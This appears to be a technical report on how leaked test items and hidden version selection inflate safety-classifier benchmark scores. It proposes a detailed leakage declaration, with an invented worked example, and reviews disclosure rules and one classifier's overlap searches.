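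Accidental leaks are rarely random, because a web crawl is more likely to pick up old prompts that many sites have copied than recent ones. Error rates in Young's tests differed by as much as 48 points between groups of public prompts, so the score can depend heavily on which items leaked.

### Estimating the effect of exposure

The simplest estimate of the effect is the gap between exposed and unexposed items, here 99.0 − 90.25 = 8.75 points, with a 95% margin of about ±2.5 points. To check quickly whether the gap could be due to chance, the evaluator can repeatedly draw and score random control subsets of 200 items from the full set. In the example, 95% of such subsets would have a recall between about 88.6% and 95.4%, so the exposed items' 99.0% is well outside the range expected by chance.

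*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) used such a control on OpenCLIP, an image classifier whose training images are public. The study searched those images for matches to ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. OpenCLIP was right on 67.65% of the 2,281 pictures with a near-identical match, compared with 54.84% of a random subset of the same size and 53.54% of pictures without a match. Its accuracy on the 271 pictures with an exact match was 60.15%, about 6 points above the rest, but the margin of error for so few pictures is also about 6 points.

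A random control can't show why the exposed items scored higher. Pictures with many copies online may be typical, easily recognised examples of their class, and OpenCLIP might have done well on them even if it had not seen them.

Averaging over all exposed items can hide opposite effects. Ramos and colleagues tested ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 1,680 validation pictures that had a near-identical match in its training set. Its accuracy was 62%, compared with 81% on pictures without a match, so exposure appeared to lower accuracy. But accuracy was 96% where the training label agreed with the test label and 31% where the two conflicted. Some of the pictures with conflicting labels are probably ambiguous and would be hard for any model, but the gap is consistent with the model having memorised its training labels. An evaluator of safety classifiers who can see the developer's labels should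 report exposed items separately according to whether those labels agree with the test labels.

To allow for the exposed items being easier or harder, an evaluator can run a second classifier that had no exposure to any of the test set. One frozen before anybody wrote the benchmark would do. The gap in the second classifier's scores measures the difference in difficulty, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of the effect of exposure. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. With invented figures for the second classifier:

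| | Recall, exposed items | Recall, unexposed items | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier under test | 99.0% | 90.25% | 8.75 |
| Reference classifier | 90.0% | 86.5% | 3.5 |
| Difference | | | 5.25 |

Exposure raised recall on the 200 leaked items by an estimated 5.25 points. These items make up a fifth of the set, so exposure raised overall recall by 0.2 × 5.25, or about 1 point, from 91% to 92%.

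This estimate is less certain than the raw gap because it combines four measured proportions. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 10.6 points, so the example doesn't quite rule out an effect of zero. But classifiers tend to miss the same items, so comparing their verdicts item by item will usually narrow the interval. Adding more reference classifiers also helps.

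The main assumption is that, without exposure, both classifiers would have had the same gap between their scores on the exposed items and on the rest. This may not hold if one classifier is much stronger, because a classifier close to 100% has little room to do better on easy items. Comparing the classifiers in log-odds, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, gives an effect of 6.1 points instead of 5.25. The assumption can also fail if the reference classifier's developer uses a different labelling policy and the exposed items include more borderline cases than the rest.

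The reference classifier must also be free of leakage. If its developer has seen some of the same items, the classifier's own gap will be too large, and subtracting it will remove part of the effect being measured. Few developers publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check this.

Finally, exposure must not have affected the other 800 items. In Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, exposure raised scores on both halves about equally, and adding reference models would not have revealed the gain.

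### Public and private halves of one benchmark

Some benchmark owners plan for this comparison by publishing part of the test set and keeping the rest private. A model that has trained on the public items should do better on them than on the private ones. AILuminate's practice and official prompts were drawn at random from one pool, so they would allow the same comparison for safety classifiers.

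Scores on random halves of a test set can still differ by several points. FACTS Grounding tests whether chat models keep to the facts in a document they are given. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a balanced random split into 860 public and 859 private items. It argues that the user requests were new to every model, although some of the source documents, which came from the web, might not be. Three of the nine tested models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also judged the answers. Averaged over these judges, the nine models' public scores ranged from 2.2 points below their private scores (OpenAI's o1-mini) to 6.7 points above (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

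If these gaps were due to chance alone, most should be within about 4 points. Two were larger, Haiku's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (5.0 points), but models from one developer often fail on the same items, so the two gaps are not really independent. A later model from the same family could score 5 points higher on the public items than on the rest without having trained on any of them. The gaps at launch are therefore a useful baseline to subtract from later ones.

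The results in *MCP-Atlas* (2026) show how much such a subtraction can depend on the choice of reference models. The benchmark gives AI agents 1,000 tasks that require outside tools, half of them public and half private. The paper reports that 19 of 20 models scored higher on the public half, so that half may just be easier. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. Subtracting the open-source average from OpenAI's leaves 4.6 points. But there were only three open-source models, and one, Kimi K2.5, scored 0.8 points lower on the public half. If the average of 3.8 includes Kimi, the other two averaged about 6.1, and subtracting that instead leaves 2.3 points. The paper treats the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination, which seems right for groups this small.

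Public and private scores can correlate highly even when exposure has inflated some or all of the public scores. *GreekMMLU* (2026), which presents a set of exam questions in Greek, reports correlations of about 0.99 between models' public and private scores and concludes that the private set is reliable. But the correlation would be the same if exposure had raised every model's public score by exactly 10 points, and a single contaminated model among dozens of clean ones would hardly change it.

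Evaluators also need to publish the public-set and private-set scores separately. The successor to FACTS Grounding, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), averages the two in its headline scores. If training on the public items raised a model's score on them by 10 points, the headline score would rise by 5, and readers couldn't tell from it that the public and private scores differed.

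### Choosing the best of several versions

A developer can raise its published score without seeing any test items, by submitting several versions and publishing the best score. Each measured score is the version's true accuracy plus some good or bad luck, which depends on the items in the test. The typical size of that luck is the standard error, which for a true accuracy of 90% on 1,000 items is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The highest score will usually include good luck and so be above that version's true accuracy.

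Choosing the highest-scoring of k versions inflates the winner's score, on average, by at most about √(2 ln k) standard errors. Let M be the largest of the k versions' chance errors, each measured in standard errors and roughly normally distributed. For any positive number t, the average of e^(tM) is at most the sum of the k separate averages, which is k·e^(t²/2). The average of M is therefore at most (ln k)/t + t/2, which is smallest when t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k). The bound doesn't require the versions to be independent or equally good.

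For 27 versions (k = 27), √(2 ln 27) is 2.57, so the inflation is at most 2.57 × 0.95, or about 2.4 points. If the versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the average inflation is about 1.9 points. The limit grows slowly, reaching 3.5 points for 1,000 versions. A developer who declares how many versions it tried lets readers calculate an upper limit on this kind of inflation, provided that it fixed all the versions before seeing any scores.

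*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. The site let selected companies test privately and did not require them to publish every result. To measure how much this could help a company, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so the difference was due to chance, and a company free to choose would have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

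The paper's simulations are harder to use because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Also, several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing, because any difference between the copies' scores must be luck.

Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from trying many of them. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that a lead chosen from 27 related versions needs the same correction as one chosen from 5 to 19 independent versions, depending on how similar the related versions are. A safety classifier submitted at 27 neighbouring thresholds would probably be near the lower end, because few of its verdicts change from one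 threshold to the next.

Yang and Chen also asked how many hidden versions a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. The top model on one public leaderboard led the next by 2.61 standard errors. If the two models were equally good, a lead that large would arise by luck with a probability of about 0.0045. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies this probability by the number of versions tried. The result stays below the usual threshold of 0.05 for up to 11 versions but reaches 0.12 for 27. Their own method, which accounts for similarity between versions, raised the maximum to between 13 and 17 versions in the main scenarios. Of the 394 leads they examined between neighbouring models on that leaderboard, 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tried only one version. For most close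 rankings, ordinary sampling error is therefore a bigger problem than hidden selection.

### Adapting to feedback

The √(2 ln k) limit no longer holds if the developer uses each score to design the next version, because later versions can then exploit the test's quirks. According to *The Ladder*, the error from a fixed list of k submissions grows roughly as √(ln k / n), where n is the number of test items, but a deliberate attack that uses earlier scores can make it grow as √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first error by about 1.4 and the second by 10.

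Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that reusing a test set can inflate a score without any intent to cheat. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and labeled every example at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half of the examples for training and half as a test set. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data, kept those that also did so in the test set, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test set but 50% on fresh data, because the analyst had used the same test set to check the attributes and then to measure the classifier.

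Their remedy, the reusable holdout, restricts what the analyst learns from each check. An algorithm called Thresholdout keeps the test set and answers queries as follows:

1. It compares the classifier's score on the training data with its score on the test set.
2. If the two are close (within about 4 points in the experiment), it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the training score was about right.
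3. If they differ by more, it returns the test score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of corrections.
4. Once the budget is spent, it stops answering.

The comparison in the first two steps is also slightly randomised. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, and in a second experiment, where some attributes were useful, the analyst could still find them.

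An outside evaluator usually has no access to the developer's training data, but Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate can come from any source. A developer could therefore submit a classifier with the recall it expects, and the evaluator could either confirm that figure or return a noisy correction. This application to safety classifiers is an inference, and the procedure would work only as long as the developer's estimates were usually good.

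The Ladder is simpler and needs no training data. It shows a developer a new score only if that score beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 1 point, submissions that score 90.0%, 90.4%, 89.7% and 91.3% would be reported as 90%, 90%, 90% and 91%. The developer can't tell that the second version did slightly better than the third, and so can't build on differences that are probably luck. A practical version adjusts the margin to the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

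When the Ladder's inventors attacked a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 labels, ordinary scoring soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed close to what chance alone would produce. They then replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition on the contest website Kaggle, and the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as the original. Because that competition had shown little overfitting to begin with, the replay shows only that the Ladder does no harm.

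The mathematical guarantees for the Ladder and Thresholdout are too weak to rely on for test sets of the usual size. With 27 submissions and 1,000 items, the Ladder's theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the reported best score is within about 31 points of the true value. Thresholdout would need about 1.4 million items to guarantee accuracy within 10 points over 100 queries, with a budget of a single correction. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with much looser ones. An evaluator who adopts either method should test its settings by simulation.

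A developer with several accounts can also weaken the Ladder, because each account receives its own replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. In a private evaluation, a developer could use subsidiaries and contractors in the same way.

Ordinary developers may do much less damage than these attacks suggest. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which scores on Kaggle's public leaderboards predicted the ranking on hidden data well, even with thousands of teams competing. It also cites work in which the ranking of models on ImageNet, which researchers had reused for years, held up on new pictures. Sculley and colleagues, who work or have worked for Kaggle, had expected the opposite.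 However, a ranking can stay the same even if every score is too high, and a buyer needs accurate scores to know how many harmful prompts will get through.

### What remains after deleting the exposed items

Evaluators often respond to a leak by removing the exposed items and rescoring. In the running example, this gives 722 out of 800, or 90.25%. Rescoring removes the benefit of recognising the 200 exposed items, but not the benefit of anything more general that the developer or the classifier learned from them.

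Seeing part of a test set can raise the score on the rest, most clearly when the seen part reveals the labelling policy. A developer who works out the policy from 200 labelled prompts can apply it to the other 800. The gap between Qwen3Guard's two modes suggests that knowing the policy can raise the score more than having seen the 200 prompts.

If the classifier's threshold was chosen using the leaked items, it also affects the results on the rest of the test set, so deleting the leaked items would not remove its effect on the score. Reporting the false positive rate at the same threshold would at least show whether any extra recall came with more false positives.

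Templates and other regularities in how a test was built can affect every item. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle competition to find artificial signals hidden in radio telescope recordings. The organisers had generated the signals at a lower numerical precision than the background, which left a tiny statistical trace that gave the answers away. A safety benchmark could have a similar flaw if a language model wrote all the harmful prompts and people wrote the harmless ones. In another competition, on predicting earthquakes, a few teams exploited summary statistics and a graph of the test data that had appeared in a research paper. Neither case involved a list of leaked items that the organisers could have deleted.

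Training on material similar to the test set can also have a large effect on scores. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

The 90.25% in the running example therefore estimates recall on unseen items from this benchmark, for a classifier whose developer may know the benchmark's policy and style. It may overestimate recall for a customer whose prompts look different or who has a different policy on what is unsafe.

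If the developer kept a version of the classifier from before the leak, an evaluator can estimate part of this wider effect. Suppose recall on the 800 unexposed items rose by 6.25 points between the old version and the new one, from 84% to 90.25%, while recall on an unrelated test set rose by only 3 points, from 80% to 83%. The extra 3.25 points on the unexposed items may come from what the developer learned through the leak. This estimate assumes that ordinary improvements would have raised both scores equally, which is doubtful if the developer was working on the kinds of harm that the benchmark covers.

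## What should a declaration of leakage contain, and where should it appear?

A declaration of leakage should let readers work out how far exposure could have changed the score. It should appear beside the score, because people copy scores into comparison tables without the footnotes. There appears to be no accepted standard for such declarations. The fields proposed here are inferred from how exposure affects a result, and existing rules cover only some of them.

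### What the developer saw

A declaration first has to state the classifier version, the benchmark version and the date of the declaration. The date matters because a developer may learn more about a leak later and issue a correction.

The next field records which kinds of material leaked, with a separate answer for items with labels, items without labels, near-duplicates, templates, source datasets, the labelling policy and scores. A phrase like "minor contamination" is too vague because the kind of material determines whether an evaluator can simply remove the exposed items and rescore the rest.

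A declaration should give the exact number of exposed items, counting harmful and harmless items separately so that readers can adjust both recall and the false positive rate. A developer could describe either 20 or 200 leaked items as "a small number of prompts", but the larger leak could have changed the score ten times as much.

Readers also need to know how the exposed items differ from the rest, since the remaining items represent the whole benchmark only if the leak was random. The developer of a classifier tested on a public benchmark can list the numbers of the exposed items. With a private benchmark, the owner can keep the list private and publish the counts and a description.

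### Who saw it, when, and what they did with it

The dates of exposure are of little use without the dates on which the developer froze each part of the classifier. Suppose a developer froze the weights on 12 May and the threshold on 20 May. Exposure on 15 May can't have changed the weights but could have influenced the threshold. Exposure on 1 June could have affected neither, although it may affect the next version. If the classifier reads written instructions at run time, the declaration also needs the date on which the developer froze those instructions.

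Job roles are more useful than names in a declaration of leakage, because readers need to know whether the people who trained the classifier or set its threshold could open the test file.

How the material leaked indicates what else may have leaked. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, list as routes web crawls, public source texts already in the training data, and stored prompts from earlier evaluations. If 200 test prompts turn up in stored server logs, the logs probably hold the rest of the test set too. If the prompts came from a supplier that sold the same batch twice, the leak is probably limited to that batch.

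The developer should then state whether staff read the material, trained on it, used it to set the threshold or choose a version, or deleted it. If they trained on it, the declaration should give the stage of training and the number of copies, since a few copies can have more effect in a small fine-tuning set than in a much larger training run. It should also give the share of exposed items whose training labels agree with the benchmark's, since memorising a conflicting label lowers the score.

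### How the developer looked for overlap

"We found no overlap" means little unless readers know how the developer searched. Most searches compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The developer picks a value for n and flags a test item if any of its n-grams, or more than a set share of them, also occur in the training data.

If a test set contains the prompt "Explain how to forge a doctor's prescription for sleeping pills" and the training data contains "Tell me how I could fake a prescription for sleeping pills", the longest run of words they share is "prescription for sleeping pills". A search for shared runs of eight words (n = 8) therefore misses the paraphrase. A search with n = 4 finds it, but also flags the test prompt if the training data contains an innocent question about the usual prescription for sleeping pills. Neither search finds translations. Safety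 prompts are also often short, and a search with n = 8 can never flag a prompt of fewer than eight words unless the developer handles short prompts separately.

Zhang and colleagues point out that developers also differ in whether they allow approximate matches and where they set the cut-off, so two companies' overlap figures may not be comparable. Some matches are only stock phrases. One of their examples is a standard opening from a US law-school admission test, "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". A match on those words doesn't show that the particular question leaked, though it suggests that the model has trained on questions of the same type.

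A developer can measure what its search misses by planting altered test items in a copy of the training data and counting how many the search finds. If the benchmark is private, its owner would have to supply or plant the items. Publishing the result would take little effort and would help readers judge how much to trust a search that found no leakage.

### Queries, gaps and money

The declaration should give the number of times the developer submitted a classifier to the test, including unreleased versions and the same version at different thresholds. It should also give the information returned each time and state whether the developer fixed all the versions in advance, because the simple upper limit on the gain from lucky selection applies only if it did.

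The developer won't know everything about the leakage. If it fine-tuned another company's language model, it can't search that company's training data. Zhang and colleagues note that even within one company, records of what went into each stage of training may be poor. A field for what nobody has measured lets readers see these gaps.

The last field records who owns the benchmark and who paid for it. A funder may have had access to the items or some influence over them, and readers can't ask about that unless they know who the funder is. For example, the research group Epoch AI published its FrontierMath benchmark before disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, attributes differences in disclosure partly to evaluators' different positions and interests. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*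 (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes an optional funding field in its dataset template.

### A completed example

The declaration below is invented, as are the classifier, the benchmark and all the figures. It adds 1,000 harmless prompts to the running example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | ExampleGuard 2.1 on SampleBench 3 (1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts). First version of this declaration, 14 September 2026. |
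| Material seen | Test prompts without the benchmark's labels; the published labelling policy; scores for ExampleGuard 2.0, overall and by category. No known contact with the benchmark's labels or templates. |
| Number and selection | 200 harmful and 60 harmless prompts, all from one supplier. Most are role-play jailbreaks, so they are not a random sample. The benchmark owner holds the list. |
| People and dates | Two data engineers received the prompts on 3 March 2026. The developer froze the weights on 12 May and the threshold on 20 May. It learned on 2 June that the prompts were test items. |
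| Route | The supplier sold the same prompts to the developer and the benchmark owner. |
| Use | The developer fine-tuned on one copy of each prompt with the supplier's labels, which match the benchmark's for 251 of the 260. It chose the threshold on other data. After version 2.0 showed weak recall on fraud, it added 3,000 new fraud prompts to the training data. |
| Search for overlap | The benchmark owner searched the fine-tuning data for shared runs of eight words and compared shorter prompts whole. It found the 260 prompts and no altered versions of others. In a trial, the same search found 58 of 100 planted paraphrases and 3 of 100 planted translations. |
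| Queries | One submission of version 2.0 (January 2026) and one of version 2.1 (June 2026). |
| Not measured | Overlap with the pretraining data of the base model, which another company built. |
| Ownership and funding | A non-profit owns SampleBench and paid for its construction. The developer paid a fee for each test. |

The scores belong next to the declaration, with 95% intervals for the unexposed items:

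| | Unexposed items | Exposed items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 722 of 800 | 198 of 200 | 920 of 1,000 |
| Recall | 90.25% (88.0% to 92.1%) | 99.0% | 92.0% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 47 of 940 | 1 of 60 | 48 of 1,000 |
| False positive rate | 5.0% (3.8% to 6.6%) | 1.7% | 4.8% |

A buyer who saw only "92% recall" would miss several things in these tables. The 90.25% recall was measured on prompts from the benchmark's other suppliers, which include fewer role-play jailbreaks than the full set. It may also be somewhat inflated because the developer used the fraud scores to decide what to add to the training data, and removing the 260 prompts doesn't undo that. However, the developer submitted version 2.1 only once, so it did not pick the highest of several scores.

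### Where to put it

A full declaration is too long for a leaderboard, so each affected score also needs a short mark that points readers to the declaration. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* puts such marks in its comparison table. A mark is harder to lose if it is stored as part of the data. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the documentation for Mozilla.ai's safety-classifier library any-guardrail, describes a registry that stores each score as a record with its own contamination field. In its example, a prompt-injection detector from the company deepset has an F1 of 0.91, and the field is set to "True" with a comment that deepset trained on the dataset used for that score.

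The registry also records the dataset revision, how its labels map to positive and negative, the metric, the threshold policy and the testing software. Two scores are treated as comparable only if all of these match. Contamination isn't on that list, so a contaminated score and a clean one can still be in the same group, distinguished only by the mark.

A yes-or-no field is also too coarse. Datasets often have separate training and test portions, and "trained on this dataset" could refer to either. Training on the test portion can invalidate the score, while training on the other portion exposes the classifier to the source but not to the test items. A short code giving the kind of exposure and the share of items affected, such as "items, 13%", would take little more space.

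The unexposed score should be the headline, with the exposed score beside it and the total last. Readers who remember only one number will then remember the one that comes closest to a blind result. This rule has some exceptions:

- If the labelling policy or the templates leaked, no unexposed items exist, and the total has to stay as the headline with a mark against it.
- If almost everything leaked, the remaining items may be too few. A recall of 90% on 100 items has a 95% interval of about 83% to 94%.
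- In a comparison of several classifiers, all of them need scores on the same items. Setting ExampleGuard's result on 800 prompts against a rival's on 1,000 would be unfair to one of them if the missing 200 are unusually easy or hard.

The mark should also distinguish "not measured" from "none found". An empty cell could mean either, and most readers will probably assume it means none was found. Mozilla's registry similarly shows a missing score as a dash, never as zero, but its documentation doesn't specify how the contamination field should look when nobody has checked.

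How much leakage "none found" rules out depends on how much the search can detect. In the invented declaration, the search caught 58% of planted paraphrases. If the training data had contained four paraphrased test prompts, the chance of missing all four would have been 0.42⁴, or about 3%, so there are probably no more than three. The search caught only 3% of planted translations. It would have had a 0.97⁹⁸, or about 5%, chance of missing 98 translated prompts, so nearly 100 could be present. If all 98 were harmful prompts that the classifier flagged, its recall on the truly unexposed harmful prompts would be 624 out of 702, or 88.9%, instead of 90.25%. These figures assume that real altered prompts are about as hard to find as the planted ones, and that the search finds or misses each one independently.

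### Exposure of the researchers

Developers can also declare exposure test by test, which suits a classifier that goes through several rounds of evaluation. Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HydroJEV*, did this in a study of water networks. They tested whether Jev, a commercial model, could tell cyberattacks from burst pipes, faulty sensors and normal events. Before generating the test data for each round, they froze its design. They analysed each test set once, and then used it only as development data for later rounds. A column headed "Design exposure" in their summary table lists the data they could see when they designed each round:

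| Round | What they tested | Design exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jev on two new test sets | Training and development data |
| 2 | The same design on larger test sets | The above, plus round 1 |
| 2, second part | Seven language models on the round 2 test sets | The above, plus Jev's results from round 2 |
| 3 | A new format for the evidence, with added rules | Rounds 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Jev combined with a slower reviewer | Designed on round 2, confirmed on round 3 |
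| 5 | The round 4 system on a second water network | The first network only |
| 6 | The round 4 system on a third network | The above, plus round 5 |

The column gives details that readers could not learn from the names of the test sets. One test set in round 2 is labelled "unseen" because the training data contained none of its event types. But Mu and colleagues had already seen results on those types in round 1, although the individual examples were new. Similarly, the seven language models answered questions on which the researchers already knew Jev's results.

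The column covers only what the researchers saw, not what Jev and the seven language models had been trained on. A declaration for a safety classifier would need a separate column for training data.

### What developers have disclosed

Zhang and colleagues checked how 30 language model developers reported train-test overlap. For each developer, they took the latest main model with published benchmark results from before September 2024, searched its documents for words such as "contamination" and "overlap", and read the passages they found. A model passed if its training data was public, or if its developer had published a specific overlap figure for its benchmarks and clearly described the method. They then gave the developers of models that failed a chance to respond.

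Nine of the 30 passed, three of them as a result of this outreach. Four had public training data and five had published an analysis. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because Google gave too little detail about the method, and the other 20 had no analysis. These figures are more than two years old and cover general language models, not safety classifiers.

A pass shows only that the developer disclosed something. Zhang and colleagues did not assess the quality of the methods, and GPT-4 was among the nine that passed even though they also use it as a cautionary example. OpenAI had reported strong results on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and said there was no contamination, but GPT-4 later solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The criteria also let developers report zero overlap implicitly by filtering test items out of the training data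 beforehand, although an n-gram filter would leave many paraphrases and translations in place.

Zhang and colleagues propose that any developer who publishes a result on a public test set should also publish either the training data or figures for its overlap with the test set, just as statisticians publish confidence intervals. Each developer would choose its own method at first. An earlier attempt to get companies to use shared tools and scripts attracted interest from Writer, Meta and Cohere but failed to spread, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of incentives.

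Developers of safety classifiers could adopt this proposal unchanged for public benchmarks, but it covers only part of what a declaration needs. A developer can't calculate overlap with a private test set it doesn't have. Readers also couldn't tell from an overlap figure whether the developer's staff had read the labelling policy or tried 20 thresholds.

### What official and voluntary rules require

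Official rules are mostly about preventing leakage and contain little about declaring it. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. Companies that sign it promise that their evaluations will have "internal validity". One optional way to demonstrate this, listed in the glossary, is to keep test data out of training, for instance by respecting canary strings (unique markers that let developers filter out test files).

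A firmer promise bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without express permission, which addresses leaks through server logs. Signatories must also give evaluation teams relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate. That access helps a team find overlap between test material and training data, but it also gives the same people both, so a declaration should say whether anyone on the team also trains the classifier. Neither the glossary entry nor the appendix on evaluations requires a public statement when test material has leaked.

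The appendix requires signatories to test how well their safety measures work, including against jailbreaks. This presumably covers a classifier that protects one of their own models. A guardrail sold separately by a smaller company would fall outside the chapter unless it was itself a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, gives guidance for outside evaluators. It advises them to consider contamination risk when choosing a benchmark, and notes that training on a benchmark's format, as well as its contents, can raise scores. It gives more detailed instructions about the evaluators' own exposure. They should adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report results on another, document how they divided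 the items, and record the settings they tried and discarded. A developer could use the same records to fill in the fields on selection and queries. But the guidance doesn't cover reporting what the developer had seen, and it excludes tests of safeguards from its scope.

The network's guidance builds on an earlier NIST draft, which was published in January 2026 and open for comment until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft sets out preliminary practices for testing language models and AI agents, and one of its three main sections covers how to analyze and report results.

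Two other voluntary standards address related problems. McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets 28 criteria, in six categories, for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used these criteria to compare three developers' reports, and a fixed list of leakage fields would allow the same kind of comparison for classifiers. The AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) quotes its requirement that evaluators get "sufficient technical access" to the system. That requirement does not cover the developer's possible access to the test, which a leakage declaration would report.

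The most practical place for a declaration may be the documentation templates that Amironesei and Dunietz drafted for NIST in July 2026. In their default template for models, they recommend describing the training and evaluation datasets, and they include an optional field for third-party tests and the access the testers had. None of the training or evaluation fields covers overlap between the two datasets. The draft excludes guardrail classifiers that companies ship as components of a larger system, though it would apply to a classifier documented as a model in its own right.

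Under the draft, anyone may write a "profile" that adds fields to the templates for a particular use and makes some of them compulsory. A benchmark owner or an industry group could therefore write a profile for safety classifiers that requires the declaration in the evaluation field, without waiting for NIST to change the templates.

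## What does a detailed declaration look like in practice?

HiveTraceGuard-Pro is a small safety classifier for Russian and English text. Its developer, HiveTraceLab, released the weights in September 2026 but kept the training data, its own test sets and the evaluation code private. Outsiders therefore depend on the developer's account of what data the classifier was trained on. The paper *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* gives overlap figures for several benchmarks, marks the affected scores, and reports results from tests repeated without the matching items, along with a result on a reserved set.

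### The search for overlap

HiveTraceLab looked for overlap twice. While assembling the training data, it compared candidate texts with four of its test sets. The first rule it tried, based on runs of four characters, removed 92% to 96% of the candidates, so it switched to runs of three words. In the stage that supplied most of the data, it dropped only exact copies of whole messages at least 40 characters long, because a stricter rule had removed too many harmless Russian texts that only shared a topic with a test item.

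After training, HiveTraceLab searched all 736,803 messages and metadata texts in the training data for items from every test set it had scored, except the reserved one. It measured containment, the share of a test item's n-grams that also occur in the training data. An item counted as overlapping if it matched exactly or its containment passed a threshold, apparently 0.7. HiveTraceLab doesn't give the n-gram length for this second search. If it were three words, a 20-word prompt would have 18 n-grams, and a copy in the training data without the last four words would match 14 of them, for a containment of 0.78.

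HiveTraceLab checked that the search worked by putting test items back into the searched text. Exact copies had a containment of 1.000, and copies shortened by a fifth reached at least 0.70 in every set. HiveTraceLab reports no such test with paraphrases or translations.

Four test sets had substantial overlap:

| Test set | Items matched | Known route |
|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections | 27.1% of 4,417 | The repository behind the test set was also a training source |
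| Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% of 1,964 | Not explained |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% of about 10,000 | Published jailbreak wording in the training data |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% of 10,166 | Not explained |

Aegis-2.0 was one of the four sets in the first search, yet 176 of its prompts still appear word for word in the training data, not counting trivial ones such as greetings. Some of them may remain because the main removal rule could not catch prompts shorter than 40 characters or prompts inside longer messages.

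The ToxicChat figure covers twice as many prompts as the 5,083 that HiveTraceLab scored. If all of the roughly 325 matches were in the scored half, the overlap there would be 6.4%.

### What word matching misses

Developers use very different rules for deciding whether a test item overlaps with the training data. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) describes several. OpenAI counted any item that shared a single n-gram with GPT-3's training data, with n between 8 and 13, and later checked three random 50-character strings for GPT-4. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) checks every 50-character string in an item and classifies the item as clean if fewer than 20% of them occur in the training data, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious in between.

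To compare such rules, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues took 13 benchmarks and seven language models whose training data they could search. For each rule, they subtracted a model's score on the items classed as clean from its score on the full benchmark. They assumed that a better rule would produce a larger difference, because it would flag the items that had really helped the model. Values of n above 8 missed many such items. Counting only the longest matching passage worked better than adding up all the matches. Suppose a 20-word prompt that has not leaked shares three five-word stock phrases with three unrelated web pages. Adding up the matches gives an overlap of 75%, while the longest match covers only 25%. However, a rule that happens to flag easy items will also produce a large difference.

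Overlap rates also need a stated denominator. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, reports matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of its training data. In a collection of ten million documents, 0.026% is 2,600 documents, enough to hold every item of many safety benchmarks. Readers of a test score need the share of test items that overlap, which is what HiveTraceLab reports.

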